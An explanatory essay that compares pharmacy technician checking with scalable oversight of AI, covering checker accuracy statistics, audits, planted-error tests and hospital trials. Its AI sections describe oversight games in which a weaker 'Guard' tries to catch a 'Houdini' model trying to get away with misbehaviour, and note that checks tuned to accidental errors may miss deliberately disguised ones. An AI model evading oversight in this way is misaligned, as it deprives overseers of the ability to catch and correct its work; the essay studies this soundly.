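# Delegating verification to less qualified checkers: what pharmacy technician checking shows about scalable oversight

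## How a pharmacy check is divided, and why AI researchers face a similar question

Pharmacy technicians are support staff who prepare medicines under a pharmacist's supervision. They enter prescriptions into a computer, count tablets, and pack and label the medicine. Traditionally, a pharmacist then inspects every package before it leaves the pharmacy. In many hospitals and some retail pharmacies, a second technician with extra training does this instead. This is technician checking, which pharmacists call "tech-check-tech" or "technician product verification".

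Researchers in AI safety, who work to keep AI systems from causing harm, face a similar problem. AI systems now produce more work than experts can read, and some of it is hard for any expert to judge. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that would let a weaker overseer, human or machine, reliably check a stronger system. Pharmacies have delegated checks to less qualified staff for decades, and studies have counted the mistakes. Those studies weren't designed with AI in mind, so applying their findings to AI is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on exactly what the pharmacist delegates.

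### From order to patient

Odukoya, Schleiden and Chui (2015), in *The Hidden Role of Community Pharmacy Technicians in Ensuring Patient Safety*, observed five community pharmacies in southwest Wisconsin for about nine hours each. An electronic prescription arrived in a queue on the pharmacy's computer. A technician, or in one pharmacy the pharmacist, entered it into the patient's record and printed a label, which one technician estimated took about 30 seconds. A technician then filled the prescription by taking the stock bottle from the shelf or the dispensing robot, counting the tablets, bottling them and attaching the label. Some also checked that the National Drug Code, which identifies each product, was the same on the stock bottle and the label. The package then went to the pharmacist, who reviewed the typed entry, the medicine in the bottle, interactions with other drugs, changes of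 dose and the patient's history in a single check. The pharmacist then bagged the medicine, counselled the patient and handed it over.

That last inspection involves two jobs: clinical review, which means judging whether the order is right for the patient, and product verification, which means checking whether the package matches the order. In the Wisconsin Legislature's September 2024 text of the state's pharmacy rules, the final check covers the label, the product, and a "drug utilization review", the American term for clinical review. A technician may check the label and product of any package that the same technician didn't fill, but a pharmacist must do the drug utilization review.

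The two jobs call for different knowledge. The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Pharmacy Practice* lists ten items for clinical review, including allergies, reasonable dose, interactions with food and other drugs, duplicated therapy and possible abuse. Working through that list requires knowing what drugs do in the body. Product verification is more like proofreading. Pharmacists in the focus groups for *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* described opening the bottle, rereading the label, checking the drug code and comparing the pills with reference images. In Kendall Hunt's technicians' textbook *The Pharmacist's Final Check*, the pharmacist compares the original prescription with the label and the stock bottle.

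Suppose a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record shows a penicillin allergy, and the technician fills the order exactly. Someone doing only product verification should pass the package because it matches the order. Only clinical review can catch the danger. Now suppose the order is sound, but the technician takes the 50 mg bottle when the order calls for 5 mg. Catching that mistake takes attention and a habit of reading labels, but no knowledge of pharmacology. A typing error at order entry doesn't clearly belong to either check. If the label repeats the error, the package and label match but are both wrong, so someone has to check the original prescription.

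Other regulators divide the work in much the same way. Under the Iowa Administrative Code's *Documented verification* (2025), the pharmacist verifies the accuracy, validity, completeness and appropriateness of the order, while a checking technician verifies accuracy only. In Canada, the Alberta College of Pharmacy requires a pharmacist to assess the patient every time the pharmacy dispenses a medicine, including refills. A technician's check of another technician's work does not meet that requirement, and the records must show who did each.

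| Step | What it consists of | Who does it under technician checking |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Putting the prescription into the patient's record | Usually a technician |
| Clinical review | Judging whether the order suits the patient | A pharmacist |
| Fill | Selecting, counting, packing and labelling | A technician |
| Product verification | Comparing the package with the approved order | A second, specially trained technician |
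| Hand-over | Giving the medicine to whoever will use or administer it | Pharmacy staff, with a pharmacist for counselling |

Product verification is easy to delegate mainly because someone with more training has already decided what should be in the package before the checker picks it up.

### What "less qualified" means

Pharmacists have much more schooling than technicians. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pharmacy Technicians*, American technicians typically need a high school diploma, and those who learn on the job usually train for less than a year. Most states regulate technicians, though requirements vary. According to the Bureau's *Pharmacists*, a pharmacist typically takes at least two years of preparatory university courses and then a Doctor of Pharmacy degree, which usually lasts four years. Pharmacists then complete supervised hours and usually take two exams, and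 every state requires them to have a licence. Median pay in 2025 was $45,750 for technicians and $140,910 for pharmacists.

Legal responsibility also differs, and delegating the task does not transfer it. Under the Wisconsin rules, a supervising pharmacist is responsible for the "operations and outcomes" of a technician's product verification. If a technician passes a wrong package, the technician has made the mistake, but a pharmacist is still accountable for the system that allowed it.

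A "less qualified" checker is still trained. A checking technician in Wisconsin must have completed an accredited program or 500 hours of selecting, labelling and packaging products. The technician then learns the common errors, practises on simulated ones, and works through a trial period in which a pharmacist rechecks everything. The checker lacks the pharmacist's broader education, but it is an open question how much of that education helps in noticing a wrong tablet. Someone who handles the same stock bottles all day might well be as good at this as a pharmacist.

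Pharmacies delegate the check to save pharmacists' time. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Technician product verification* (2025) permits the practice "for the purpose of redirecting pharmacist time to clinical services". Pharmacists can still do the check, but they are expensive and are needed more for other work.

### Hospital carts and community counters

If a checker misses a wrong package, the safeguards that might still catch it differ between a hospital and a retail pharmacy. Most American hospitals use unit-dose dispensing, in which each dose arrives in its own package, ready to give. Murray and Shojania, in *Unit-Dose Drug Distribution Systems*, trace the method to the 1960s and describe a common version. Pharmacists verify the doctors' orders, technicians load a cart with one drawer for each patient, and pharmacists check the drawers before the cart goes to the ward. Nurses give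 the doses and initial a record for each one. The next day a fresh cart replaces the old one, and a single set of carts may hold thousands of doses.

In this version, clinical review already happens before the fill and product verification after it, so a hospital that wants technicians to check the drawers can change that one step and leave the rest alone. In the Wisconsin pharmacies that Odukoya and colleagues observed, the pharmacist did both jobs in a single check, so those pharmacies would have to separate the two jobs before delegating verification.

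The other difference is that a nurse who knows the patient and has the medication record at hand may notice a wrong drug before the patient swallows it. But nurses also make errors. Murray and Shojania cite an analysis of 334 medication errors at two hospitals, in which 38% arose when nurses gave the medicine and 11% during pharmacy dispensing.

A patient may take a community prescription at home for weeks before anyone in health care sees it again. The Wisconsin rules reflect this. In a hospital or similar institution, a technician may check a product only if an authorized person will administer it there. In a community pharmacy, someone who is not a pharmacist must be able to check the medicine. The pharmacy can make this possible by dispensing it in the manufacturer's packaging or printing a description of it on the label. If it does neither, the pharmacist can show the patient the medicine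 along with a written description. Each option gives the patient something to compare the tablets with, but a patient reading a label at home is surely a weaker safeguard than a nurse with a chart. An error rate low enough for a hospital pharmacy may therefore be too high for a community pharmacy.

### Scalable oversight

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from training on data, and today's leading models write text and computer code. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. An overseer judges the work and can correct or stop it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, count humans, smaller models and groups of imperfect evaluators as possible overseers. They add that agents make oversight harder because an agent's errors can accumulate over a long task and its actions have effects in the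 world.

Researchers use two definitions of scalable oversight, and the comparison with pharmacies depends on which one is meant. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives both. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to use limited human oversight effectively when training AI. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as how to supervise systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". More recent usage leans toward the second definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, and warns that some might not scale to superhuman systems.

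Both shortages are already visible. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says human supervision scales badly when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. Bodkin and colleagues expect human reviewers to be unable to keep up with AI's speed well before its work becomes too difficult for them to review. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", wrote that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of a model read what another has produced. These are remarks by individuals, but Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen.

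Difficulty is the more serious problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a possible "dependency trap", in which people most want AI's help where expert human judgment is unreliable or scarce, yet need human judgment to know whether the help is any good. They write that the research problem is usually posed as how a weaker but trusted judge can get useful work out of a powerful but untrusted model without taking its word for things.

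How much weaker the judge is, on some stated measure, is the capability gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measure it with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. If the two have ratings G and H at that particular game, the Guard wins with probability

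p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues distinguish these game ratings from a model's general rating, which they take from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. In their account, general ability doesn't affect play until it reaches some minimum. Skill at the game then rises with general ability up to a second threshold and stops rising beyond it, as in tic-tac-toe, where two superintelligent players always draw.

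So a wide gap in general ability can disappear on a simple enough task. By analogy only, this would explain how a pharmacy technician with a year's training could match a pharmacist with six or more years at university. Both may already be as good as possible at comparing a package with an order.

### Weaker than whom?

Comparing technician checking with AI oversight requires specifying whom the checker is weaker than. In technician checking, the checker is weaker than the pharmacist who used to do the checking, but not weaker than the person who did the work. North Dakota's template policy, in the TCT Pilot Project Committee's *TCT Toolkit* (2023), requires the "filler" to be a registered technician and describes the "checker" as specifically trained and qualified to check medications that another technician has dispensed. The checker thus belongs to the same profession as the filler and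 has additional training for the task. In the AI problem that Bowman and colleagues pose, the overseer is weaker than the system that produces the work.

This difference matters for every pharmacy result, because most of the reasons to trust technician checking depend on it. The checker could have done the fill and knows from experience how fills go wrong. The filler has no skill that the checker lacks and no reason to disguise a mistake, whereas the Houdini in Engels and colleagues' experiments is trying to win. The Wisconsin rules come closest to the AI case in the trial period, when a technician may practise checking packages that a pharmacist filled. Even then, the pharmacist's extra training makes little difference, since counting thirty tablets is the same job for both.

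Pharmacy practice fits the 2016 definition much better. The pharmacist could do the check but has too little time, like a programmer who understands the code but cannot read all of it. Pharmacy's experience is therefore fairly direct evidence, though still by analogy, about what happens when an expert who is short of time delegates a check.

Some AI researchers want to make the harder problem more like the pharmacy's. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), an opinion paper, proposes that human reviewers stop judging each change to a program once the AI is more capable than they are. They would instead approve the decisions and contracts (short statements of what the software must do) against which each change is checked, because these are stable and far fewer than the changes. The approved order serves the same purpose in a pharmacy. Once a pharmacist has settled what should be in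 the package, someone else can compare the package with the order. Under the proposal, a machine could do the equivalent check on software. But a page of requirements seems unlikely to specify most large programs as completely as a prescription specifies a bottle of tablets, and someone would still have to judge whatever the page leaves open.

A pharmacist who doubts a technician's checks can audit them by opening a sample of the packages and counting the errors. This works because the pharmacist can tell whether a package is correct. An AI overseer may not have this option, because nobody can do such an audit when the AI system's work is beyond every available expert.

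## What "99.9% accurate" means for a checker

When pharmacists audit a technician's checks, they usually report "accuracy", the percentage of packages that are right after the check. A figure like 99.9% depends on the checker's skill, but also heavily on how carefully someone else filled the packages. The same is true of any checker, including an AI model that reviews another model's code.

The fill error rate, p, is the share of packages that are wrong before anyone checks them. The detection rate, s, is the share of those wrong packages that the checker catches. If staff correct every error the checker catches, the share of packages still wrong afterwards is

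residual error rate = p(1 − s)

and accuracy is 100% minus that. Suppose technicians fill 10,000 packages and get 20 of them wrong, so that p is 0.2%. A checker who catches 18 of the 20 leaves two and scores 99.98%. A checker who signs for every package without looking leaves all 20 and scores 99.8%.

| Fill error rate (p) | Residual error and accuracy if s = 0% | If s = 90% | If s = 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
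| 0.2% | 0.2% (99.8% accurate) | 0.02% (99.98%) | 0.006% (99.994%) |
| 1% | 1% (99%) | 0.1% (99.9%) | 0.03% (99.97%) |
| 5% | 5% (95%) | 0.5% (99.5%) | 0.15% (99.85%) |

A checker who approves every package unopened in a pharmacy with careful fillers can score higher than one who catches nine errors in ten in a pharmacy with careless fillers. *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* reports how often one pharmacy's staff caught errors before medicines went out. They caught errors in 0.204% of prescribed medicines before the pharmacy installed robots, and in 0.054% and 0.044% in two later periods. Unless many more errors slipped through, a checker who approved everything after the robots arrived would have scored about 99.95%.

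*Double-Checking* (David U, 2003) reprints a bulletin from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices that uses the same multiplication. The bulletin assumes that 5% of packages are wrong and that a checker misses 5% of the errors, so 0.25% of packages reach patients wrong. This is a good first estimate, but it treats s as a fixed property of the checker, and U explains that it also depends on where the error comes from. A second person is unlikely to repeat the first person's mental slip, but both will probably miss an error that comes from the task itself, such as a screen that shows decimal points badly. In the bulletin's example, a pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation, also got 0.068, and misread the 0.68 on the screen as the expected number.

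The detection rate s therefore depends on the mix of errors as well as on the checker, so it can change even if the checker works exactly as before. The dispensing robots changed the mix. Caught errors of strength fell from 0.052% to zero, while caught errors of quantity fell only from 0.107% to 0.028%.

### The auditor misses errors too

An audit counts only the errors that the auditor finds. If the auditor finds a share a of whatever the checker left behind, then

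observed error rate = p(1 − s)a

Technicians and pharmacists could each leave errors in 0.1% of packages and still have different reported error rates. If a careful pharmacist audits the technicians' packages and finds 90% of the remaining errors, the technicians' reported rate is 0.09%. If the hospital relies on nurses to report errors in the pharmacists' packages, and the nurses notice 30% of them, the pharmacists' reported rate is 0.03%. The technicians' error rate then looks three times as high, although the two groups did equally well.

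In *Pharmacy Technician Refill Checking*, Klammer and Ensom (1994) guarded against this at a Vancouver hospital. The investigator audited the work of both groups, and a pharmacist or trained technician also audited on a crossover basis. In *Pharmacy Technician Unit Dose Certification Program*, Paluck, Thompson and Dumontet (1995) used a log of problems that wards had reported to the pharmacy at Riverview Hospital in British Columbia. It listed 33 errors in 208,592 strips of medicine. By that count, technicians and pharmacists together were about 99.98% accurate, but Paluck and colleagues acknowledge that nursing records are incomplete. If the wards reported only one error in ten, the true figure was about 99.84%.

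The accuracy rate also depends on the denominator. Paluck and colleagues logged at most one error per order (an eight-day supply of a medicine) but divided the total by the number of strips. Their standard for certifying technicians allowed two errors per 1,200 strips, or 100 orders, which is 99.8% accuracy by strip but 98% by order.

To estimate s from ordinary work, researchers need to count the errors the checker caught and the errors an auditor found afterwards. *Accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in identifying dispensing errors* (1994), a study of three Washington State hospitals, reports both. The estimate is still too high if the auditor misses errors. If a checker catches 80 errors out of 100 and the auditor finds half of the other 20, the apparent detection rate is 80 out of 90, or 89%, when the true rate is 80%.

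### False alarms

Checkers can also reject correct packages. The accuracy figure ignores these false alarms, so a checker who rejected every package would score 100%, since no wrong package would leave the pharmacy. The detection rate also ignores false alarms, so it is informative only when reported with the false alarm rate, f, which is the share of correct packages that the checker rejects.

*The reliability of operators when visually inspecting parenteral drugs* (Sadeghipour and Bugmann, 2007) measured both. Eleven inspectors at Geneva's hospital pharmacy examined test kits of 90 clean vials and 10 that contained particles. On average they caught 65% of the contaminated vials and accepted 93% of the clean ones, but individuals varied widely. One inspector found all ten contaminated vials and rejected 17 clean ones, while another found three and rejected 14 clean ones. To pass the test,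 an inspector had to find 80% of the contaminated vials, but there was no limit on false alarms, so an inspector who rejected all 100 vials would have passed. Spotting particles less than half a millimetre across is harder than reading a label, so these detection rates shouldn't be applied to product verification.

Technicians and pharmacists with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how many false alarms they raise. *Technicians checking technicians* (1997), a newsletter article, describes a Minnesota dialysis program in which both groups checked the same 10,608 syringes. The technicians were 99.83% accurate and the pharmacists 99.86%. The technicians missed 17 errors and the pharmacists 14, but the technicians rejected 70 syringes that were within limits and the pharmacists only four. The article's counts don't quite add up, but however they are interpreted, both groups caught roughly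 85% of the wrong syringes. About 1% of the syringes were filled wrongly, so accuracy would have been about 99% with no check at all. The program later required its checking technicians to stay at 99.75% in monthly audits, which at that error rate means catching about three errors in four.

When errors are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. The share of rejected packages that are really wrong is

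ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With p at 0.2%, s at 97% and f at 1%, a checker who handles 10,000 packages rejects about 19 wrong ones and 100 right ones, so five rejections in six are mistaken. Someone must then recheck each rejected package. If that person is a pharmacist, false alarms use up some of the time delegation was supposed to save. A pharmacist who keeps finding nothing wrong may also start to approve rejected packages without checking them carefully. Still, a recheck takes minutes and a wrong drug can kill, so a pharmacy can reasonably accept many false alarms for each error it catches.

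### What small counts can show

An audit that finds no errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is r, the chance that n packages in a row are all correct is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, so after n packages with no errors, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, drug-safety specialists use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had.

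A pharmacist who audits 500 packages and finds no errors can rule out only error rates above 0.6%. In a pharmacy where p, the error rate with no check, is 0.2%, that upper limit is three times p. A checker with a 90% detection rate would reduce the residual rate there to 0.02%, but showing that the rate is below 0.02% requires auditing 15,000 packages without finding an error. A checker whose residual rate was exactly 0.02% would fail that test 95% of the time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the events. If an auditor of n packages finds only a share a of the errors, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3/(na).

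Studies that compare technicians with pharmacists have a related problem. Several found no significant difference, but this does not prove that the two groups are equally good. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that the usual p-value can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) add in *Replication of null results* that researchers can almost always get a non-significant result by keeping the sample small enough.

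Suppose a pharmacy has a fill error rate of 0.2%, and a pharmacist who catches 90% of errors and a technician who catches none each check 2,500 packages. On average, the pharmacist misses 0.5 errors and the technician misses five. If a perfect auditor then finds no errors in the pharmacist's packages and five in the technician's, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the study would report no significant difference between the two checkers even though the technician caught no errors.

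Klammer and Ensom calculated that they needed 2,500 refills in each phase for an 80% chance of telling 98% accuracy from 99%. By the standard formula, telling 99.8% from 99.9% takes about 23,500 in each group.

A non-inferiority test is more useful because it checks whether technicians are worse than pharmacists by more than a stated margin. Researchers choose the margin before they collect data, then calculate a confidence interval for the difference in error rates. Technicians pass only if the whole interval lies below the margin. *Assessment of technology-assisted technician verification of compounded intravenous sterile preparations* (Abbasi and Franz, 2024) used this kind of design to compare technicians with pharmacists at a single centre.

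The wider the margin, the easier the test is to pass. If the error rate before checking, p, is 0.2% and pharmacists leave 0.02%, skipping the check adds 0.18 percentage points of error. With a margin of 0.2 points, skipping the check could pass as no worse than a pharmacist's check in a large enough study. The margin therefore has to be well below the benefit of checking. Both groups also need the same kinds of packages and equally thorough auditors.

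For serious errors, the required numbers become very large. Suppose pharmacists leave a serious error in one package in 10,000, and a hospital would accept at most twice that from technicians. Both the expected rate, r, and the margin, d, are then 0.0001. For a 2.5% risk of approving technicians who are worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of approving technicians who are truly as good, the number of packages in each group is about

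n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2r / d² ≈ 157,000

An auditor would have to recheck all of the doses without missing a serious error. The Washington State study audited 49,718 doses checked by pharmacists and 55,470 checked by technicians, about a third of what this test would need.

### Planting errors on purpose

Testers can measure detection with far fewer packages if they plant the errors themselves, because then they know how many there are to find. If a checker's true detection rate is 97%, about 280 planted errors are enough to estimate it to within two percentage points. At a fill error rate of 0.2%, testers would need 140,000 ordinary packages to get as many natural errors.

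Early studies seldom reported detection rates. In *Review of Tech-Check-Tech* (*Journal of Pharmacy Technology*, 2002), Wilson searched two databases and found ten studies with data comparing technicians and pharmacists as checkers. Only two gave detection rates, which averaged 97% for technicians and 94% for pharmacists. If 1% of packages were wrong, those rates would produce accuracies of 99.97% and 99.94%, which look almost identical even though the pharmacists missed twice as many errors. Two studies are weak evidence that technicians are better, and Wilson's main conclusion was only that nothing in the literature suggested states shouldn't allow technicians to check hospital unit-dose carts. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because eight of the ten studies gave no detection rates.

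Tests with planted errors tend to give high detection rates. Pharmacy Times (2003) cites studies in which checkers caught 93% to 97% of the errors that researchers had planted in simulated orders and medication carts. It also reports that community pharmacists rechecked 5,700 completed prescriptions awaiting pickup and found errors in 4.2% of them. Prescriptions at that stage have normally passed the final check. If that check had caught 95% of errors, an absurd 84% of the prescriptions must have been wrong before it. The pharmacists judged the errors potentially significant for the patient in only 2.1% of prescriptions, but even that rate implies that 42% had such errors before the check. Either the everyday check catches far less than 95% of errors, or the pharmacists doing the recheck counted kinds of error that the simulations left out, and probably both are true.

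One likely reason for the gap is that people check more carefully when they know they are being tested. Klammer and Ensom told both groups that their checking was being assessed. This treated the groups equally, but it may have made both more accurate than they would be on an ordinary day.

Tests also usually contain many more errors than real work does. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in 50% of images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people became more willing to answer that nothing was there, with no reliable change in their ability to tell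 targets from other items. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. Applying this to pharmacy is an extrapolation, and the laboratory results may overstate the effect there. The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and pharmacy checkers rarely get such feedback.

Planting a few unannounced errors in everyday work partly avoids both problems. Airports already do this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require a system that adds images of weapons to X-rays of travellers' bags. Screeners learn at once when they have spotted a planted image, and in the American program those whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

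Planted targets can also make people better at searching, but only for similar targets. Becker and colleagues had students look for a rare T or O among similar letters, and added trials with a planted target and feedback. In one experiment, detection in the ordinary trials rose from 68% to 76%. But when every planted target was of one kind, detection of the other kind did not improve. Similarly, a pharmacy that plants only wrong-strength errors may teach its checkers to look for those, and then overestimate how well they catch other errors.

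Scoring a test by overall accuracy can undo the benefit of planting errors in it. Riverview Hospital's certification test put three or four errors in the cassettes for each of six wards, 18 to 24 in all, but required technicians to check 99.8% of strips correctly. If the cassettes held 1,200 strips, a technician could miss two planted errors and pass. If they held 6,000, a technician could miss ten, around half of them, and pass. A pass mark based on the share of planted errors caught would not depend on how many correct strips the cassettes held.

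The hardest problem to fix is that invented mistakes may not resemble natural ones. A tester might put a red capsule among white tablets, which anyone would notice, whereas a real filler picks the wrong bottle because it looks like the right one, which can fool the checker too. Copying planted errors from a log of real mistakes helps, but the log holds only mistakes that somebody eventually caught. A detection rate for accidental errors also doesn't guarantee any minimum rate for errors that someone deliberately chose to get past the checker.

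## Hospital studies comparing technicians with pharmacists

Between 1978 and 2002, researchers in American and Canadian hospitals repeatedly compared how well technicians and pharmacists checked unit-dose medicines. In most of these trials, the technicians left fewer errors in the packages, in some cases less than a quarter as many. The trials provide much weaker evidence about why, because the two groups often checked different packages in different weeks, and the technicians had usually taken a special course in checking.

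### The first comparisons

Becker, Johnson and Longe published the earliest of the main trials in 1978, set in a small satellite pharmacy that served the medical wards of a teaching hospital. *Incidence, type and causes of dispensing errors*, a review of 60 papers by James, Barlow and colleagues (2009), reports that observers found 45 errors in 2,420 doses checked by pharmacists (1.86%) and 21 in 2,403 doses checked by technicians (0.87%). If the two groups were equally good, a gap that wide would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

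A residual error rate of 1.86% is high for a hospital, and the counts alone can't show whether the cause was the filling, the checking or unusually strict observers. A single satellite pharmacy also has few staff, so one unusually good or bad checker could account for much of the difference.

Woller, Stuart and colleagues followed in 1991 with a trial at three Minnesota hospitals. Klammer and Ensom cite it among the trials in which technicians checked at least as well as pharmacists. James and colleagues report only one residual error rate for it, 0.06%, and don't give the number of errors or doses for either group. At that rate, 5,000 doses contain three errors on average, so without the counts we can't tell how large a difference between technicians and pharmacists the trial could have missed.

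Two lesser-known results favour technicians. Gmerek and Ashby reported in a 1990 conference abstract that technicians left errors in 0.32% of doses and pharmacists in 0.86%. At another teaching hospital in the review by James and colleagues, technicians left 10 errors in 7,571 doses (0.13%) and pharmacists 34 in 3,116 (1.09%). This eightfold difference is hard to attribute to ability alone, since both groups were competent and were comparing packages with orders. The packages, the auditors or the working conditions probably differed as well.

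### Audited trials in Vancouver and Washington State

Klammer and Ensom's trial at St. Paul's Hospital in Vancouver is small, but it shows which errors the checkers missed. Technicians there refilled each patient's medicines every three days. Pharmacists checked the refills for two weeks, then one specially trained technician checked them for two weeks. The pharmacists missed 20 errors in 1,960 refills (1.0%), and the technician missed six in 2,376 (0.3%).

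| Error left after the check | Pharmacists | Technician |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong strength | 1 | 0 |
| Expired drug | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong number of doses | 7 | 0 |
| Missing auxiliary label | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong auxiliary label | 4 | 1 |
| Checker's initials missing | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 6 |

An auxiliary label carries an extra instruction, such as a warning to take the medicine with food. Of the pharmacists' 20 errors, 18 involved labels or dose counts. Klammer and Ensom thought that only a wrong drug or a wrong strength could have harmed a patient. The pharmacists made two errors of that kind and the technician made none. If the technician and the pharmacists were equally good, there would be about a one in five chance that both errors would fall among the pharmacists' refills. The trial shows that this technician was more careful about labels and counts, but not whether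 the technician was any better at catching dangerous mistakes.

The hospital ran the same comparison on refills of intravenous medicines. Pharmacists missed two errors in 2,617 doses, and technicians missed three in 2,560. Two of the technicians' three were cases of missing initials. Five errors are too few to show which group checked more accurately.

The main weakness is that a single technician did all the unit-dose checking in the second phase, so the trial compared one technician with several pharmacists, no matter how many refills that technician checked. The phases also ran one after the other, and the investigator who audited both could tell from the date whether the technician or a pharmacist had done the checking.

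In their budget, Klammer and Ensom estimated that checking took 3,468 hours a year. If technicians did it, a pharmacist would still spend an hour each working day on quality assurance, or about 260 hours a year. That is about one hour of a pharmacist's time for every 13 hours of delegated checking. Each new checker would also need a three-day course. After these costs, the hospital would save about 21,000 Canadian dollars a year, 18% of what it spent on pharmacists' checks.

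The Washington State study, *Accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in identifying dispensing errors*, was far larger. From August to October 1991, pharmacists at three large hospitals checked drawers that technicians had filled. From November to January, specially trained technicians did the checking. Investigators rechecked a random sample from each period and found that pharmacists had overlooked 107 errors in 49,718 doses (0.215%) and technicians had overlooked 50 in 55,470 (0.090%).

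The investigators rated 27 of the pharmacists' missed errors (25.2%) and 16 of the technicians' (32.0%) as potentially serious, or about 54 and 29 per 100,000 doses. The technicians therefore seem to have missed potentially serious errors less often too, although the difference is borderline and could be due to chance.

The published abstract is ambiguous about how many errors each group caught. It gives the daily rate of errors identified as 0.0125 for pharmacists and 0.0119 for technicians, with a percent sign after the pharmacists' margin of error and none after the technicians'. Read as percentages, the figures imply that pharmacists caught about six errors in the audited sample while missing 107, a detection rate near 5%. Read as proportions, they imply that pharmacists caught about 620 and technicians about 660. The detection rates are then

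pharmacists: 620 / (620 + 107) ≈ 85%

technicians: 660 / (660 + 50) ≈ 93%

The second reading is much more plausible. It also fits a result James and colleagues list from an American tertiary hospital, where staff caught 4,016 of 5,075 errors (79%) before the doses left the pharmacy. But 85% and 93% are inferences from an unclear abstract, and they are too high if the investigators also missed some errors.

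On this reading, the technicians checked drawers that had been filled more accurately. The fill error rate was about 1.28% in their period and 1.47% in the pharmacists'. Pharmacists who missed 15% of errors would have left an error rate of 0.19% in the technicians' period, compared with the 0.215% they left in their own. Better filling therefore accounts for about a fifth of the technicians' advantage, and the rest must come from the checkers or their working conditions.

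### Certification by planted errors

Paluck and colleagues studied technicians at Riverview Hospital who had been certified by passing a test containing planted errors. Technicians could take the test only after completing a college-based training course and at least six months of full-time work. A supervising pharmacist audited the certified technicians every quarter. Over seven months in 1992, seven certified technicians and five pharmacists checked cassettes side by side, so the comparison avoids the problem of studying the two groups in successive phases.

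The wards reported 23 errors in the 154,132 strips that pharmacists had checked (1.5 per 10,000) and 10 in the 54,460 that technicians had checked (1.8 per 10,000). Paluck and colleagues found no significant difference, but with only 33 errors, the data are consistent with technicians missing anywhere from 40% fewer errors per strip than pharmacists to 2.6 times as many.

Relying on ward reports weakens the result further. James and colleagues describe a comparison at a mail-order pharmacy in which observers found 16 errors in 3,337 prescriptions and incident reports recorded none. If Riverview's nurses noticed only the obvious errors, technicians and pharmacists could differ on all the rest with no sign of it in the log. More than 60% of the logged errors involved a wrong strength or a mixture of strengths. Nurses might be good at noticing these errors, or technicians and pharmacists might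 both be prone to missing them.

The certification test contained 18 to 24 planted errors, and the number a candidate could miss and still pass depended on how many strips the cassettes held. In the 1992 study, the whole pharmacy checked about 6,800 strips a week. If the test used one week's cassettes, it can't have contained many more strips than that, so a candidate could miss at most 13 errors. At that limit, a candidate who missed 13 of 18 errors could pass with a detection rate of 28%.

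Even when the pass mark is based on the share of planted errors found, 20 errors are too few for a reliable result. If the pass mark is 18 of 20, a candidate who catches 80% of errors in the long run would pass about one time in five, and one who catches 90% would fail about one time in three. With 100 planted errors and a pass mark of 86, each of these wrong results would happen less than one time in ten.

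*Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication* (Ambrose, Saya and colleagues, 2002) describes a stricter certification at two hospitals in Los Angeles County. Technicians' accuracy in certification exceeded 99.8%, and so did the lower end of its confidence interval. Requiring the lower end to exceed 99.8% guards against a lucky result in a small sample. By the rule of three, even a technician who makes no errors must check about 1,500 doses to meet this standard. Because the standard is still based on accuracy, it is easier to meet when the cassettes have been filled carefully.

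In the trial, auditors first measured how well 29 pharmacists checked doses. The hospitals then trained and certified technicians, and auditors measured the technicians' checking during their daily work. James and colleagues list 172 errors missed by pharmacists in 35,829 doses and 178 missed by technicians in 161,740. Pharmacists were therefore 99.52% accurate and technicians 99.89%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

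The pharmacists' accuracy of 99.52% was below the 99.8% that the hospitals required of technicians, so pharmacists held to the same standard would have needed retraining. Pharmacy Times' *Tech-Check-Tech Programs* wrongly reports that everyone in the trial met the standard.

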